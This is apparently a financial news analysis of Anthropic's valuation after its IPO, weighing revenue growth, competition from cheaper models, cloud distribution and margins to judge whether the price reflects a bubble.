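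Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time of the October warnings, about an eighth of its value at the IPO. Its quarterly revenue has since grown twelvefold. Investors valued the company at about 33 times yearly revenue in October, 22 times at the offer price and 32 times on 4 December. So far its value has risen no faster than its sales. That is evidence against pure speculation, though a company has to become profitable eventually, and Anthropic's growth is already slowing.

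Some professional investors stayed away from the IPO. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes" because so much was unknown about the size of the market and about moats, the advantages that stop competitors from taking a company's customers. Near-equal models would be a sign that AI developers lack such an advantage.

### Why customers might keep paying more

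The best model can be worth a much higher price if mistakes are expensive. Suppose each failed programming task costs a company $20 of an engineer's time. A leading model charges $2 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, so the average cost per task, including failures, is $4. A rival charges a tenth as much, $0.20, but succeeds only 80% of the time, so its average cost is higher, at $4.20.

If the rival improves to 85%, its average cost falls to $3.20 and the customer should switch. In this example the leader keeps its customer only while it is more than nine percentage points ahead. A mistake in summarising a support call may cost a few cents, so almost no lead would justify the price difference there. Airbnb uses Chinese models for this kind of work.

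OpenAI's recent trouble shows that models with similar scores on general tests can differ in ways that matter a lot to customers. GPT-6.2 was near the top of the Intelligence Index when it came out in November, but several early testers disliked it, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of customers' spending on programming interfaces, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. The episode also shows how quickly a leading company can lose sales after one unpopular release.

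A leader can stay ahead by releasing new models faster than rivals match the old ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, at a lower price, five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Fable 5.1 on one index. Anthropic can keep charging a premium as long as enough customers need the newest model, but it has to pay for the research behind each release.

Distribution can protect an AI company even if it doesn't have the best model. ChatGPT has 100 million paying users, many of whom will not compare models every month. Large companies often prefer to buy AI through the cloud provider they already use. This helps Anthropic reach customers, but it gives much of the advantage to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. Their marketplaces handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its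 revenue, though some of them may buy through those marketplaces, so decisions by a few companies could change its sales considerably.

The most optimistic argument is that AI will soon improve itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, self-improving AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. An investor might see a 10% chance that Anthropic becomes worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it becomes worth $800 billion. The weighted average is $1.72 trillion, close to the company's value after the first day of trading, even though the shares would most likely lose more than half their value.

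### Telling a bubble from a justified price

A price is justified if a reasonable estimate of future profits supports it. In a bubble, people pay more than that because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. A later fall in the shares would not prove that there had been a bubble, because a reasonable estimate can turn out wrong. AI could also succeed even if there had been a bubble. Internet use grew enormously after 2000, but the network equipment maker Cisco took until December 2025 to regain its March 2000 share price.

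Margins are the most useful evidence, because competition affects them before it affects sales. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. The company mainly blames expensive short-term computing power. If that is right, the margin should recover as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available. If it keeps falling after that, price competition is the more likely cause.

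It would also help to know how much revenue comes from each company's newest models. If customers move routine work to open-weight models but keep paying for the best model on difficult tasks, spending on the newest models should hold up even as older ones lose sales. If companies also have to cut the prices of their newest models sharply within weeks of a Chinese release, their lead is worth less than investors assume.

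Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter, and OpenAI will have to disclose its own before it goes public. Anthropic's next results will cover the period in which Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared and Fable's price fell by a fifth. If Anthropic's revenue grows well above 20% with a stable margin, it could reach the $233 billion in less than two years. If revenue grows 10% and the margin falls, the company would need more than five years to reach the revenue its first-day price required.
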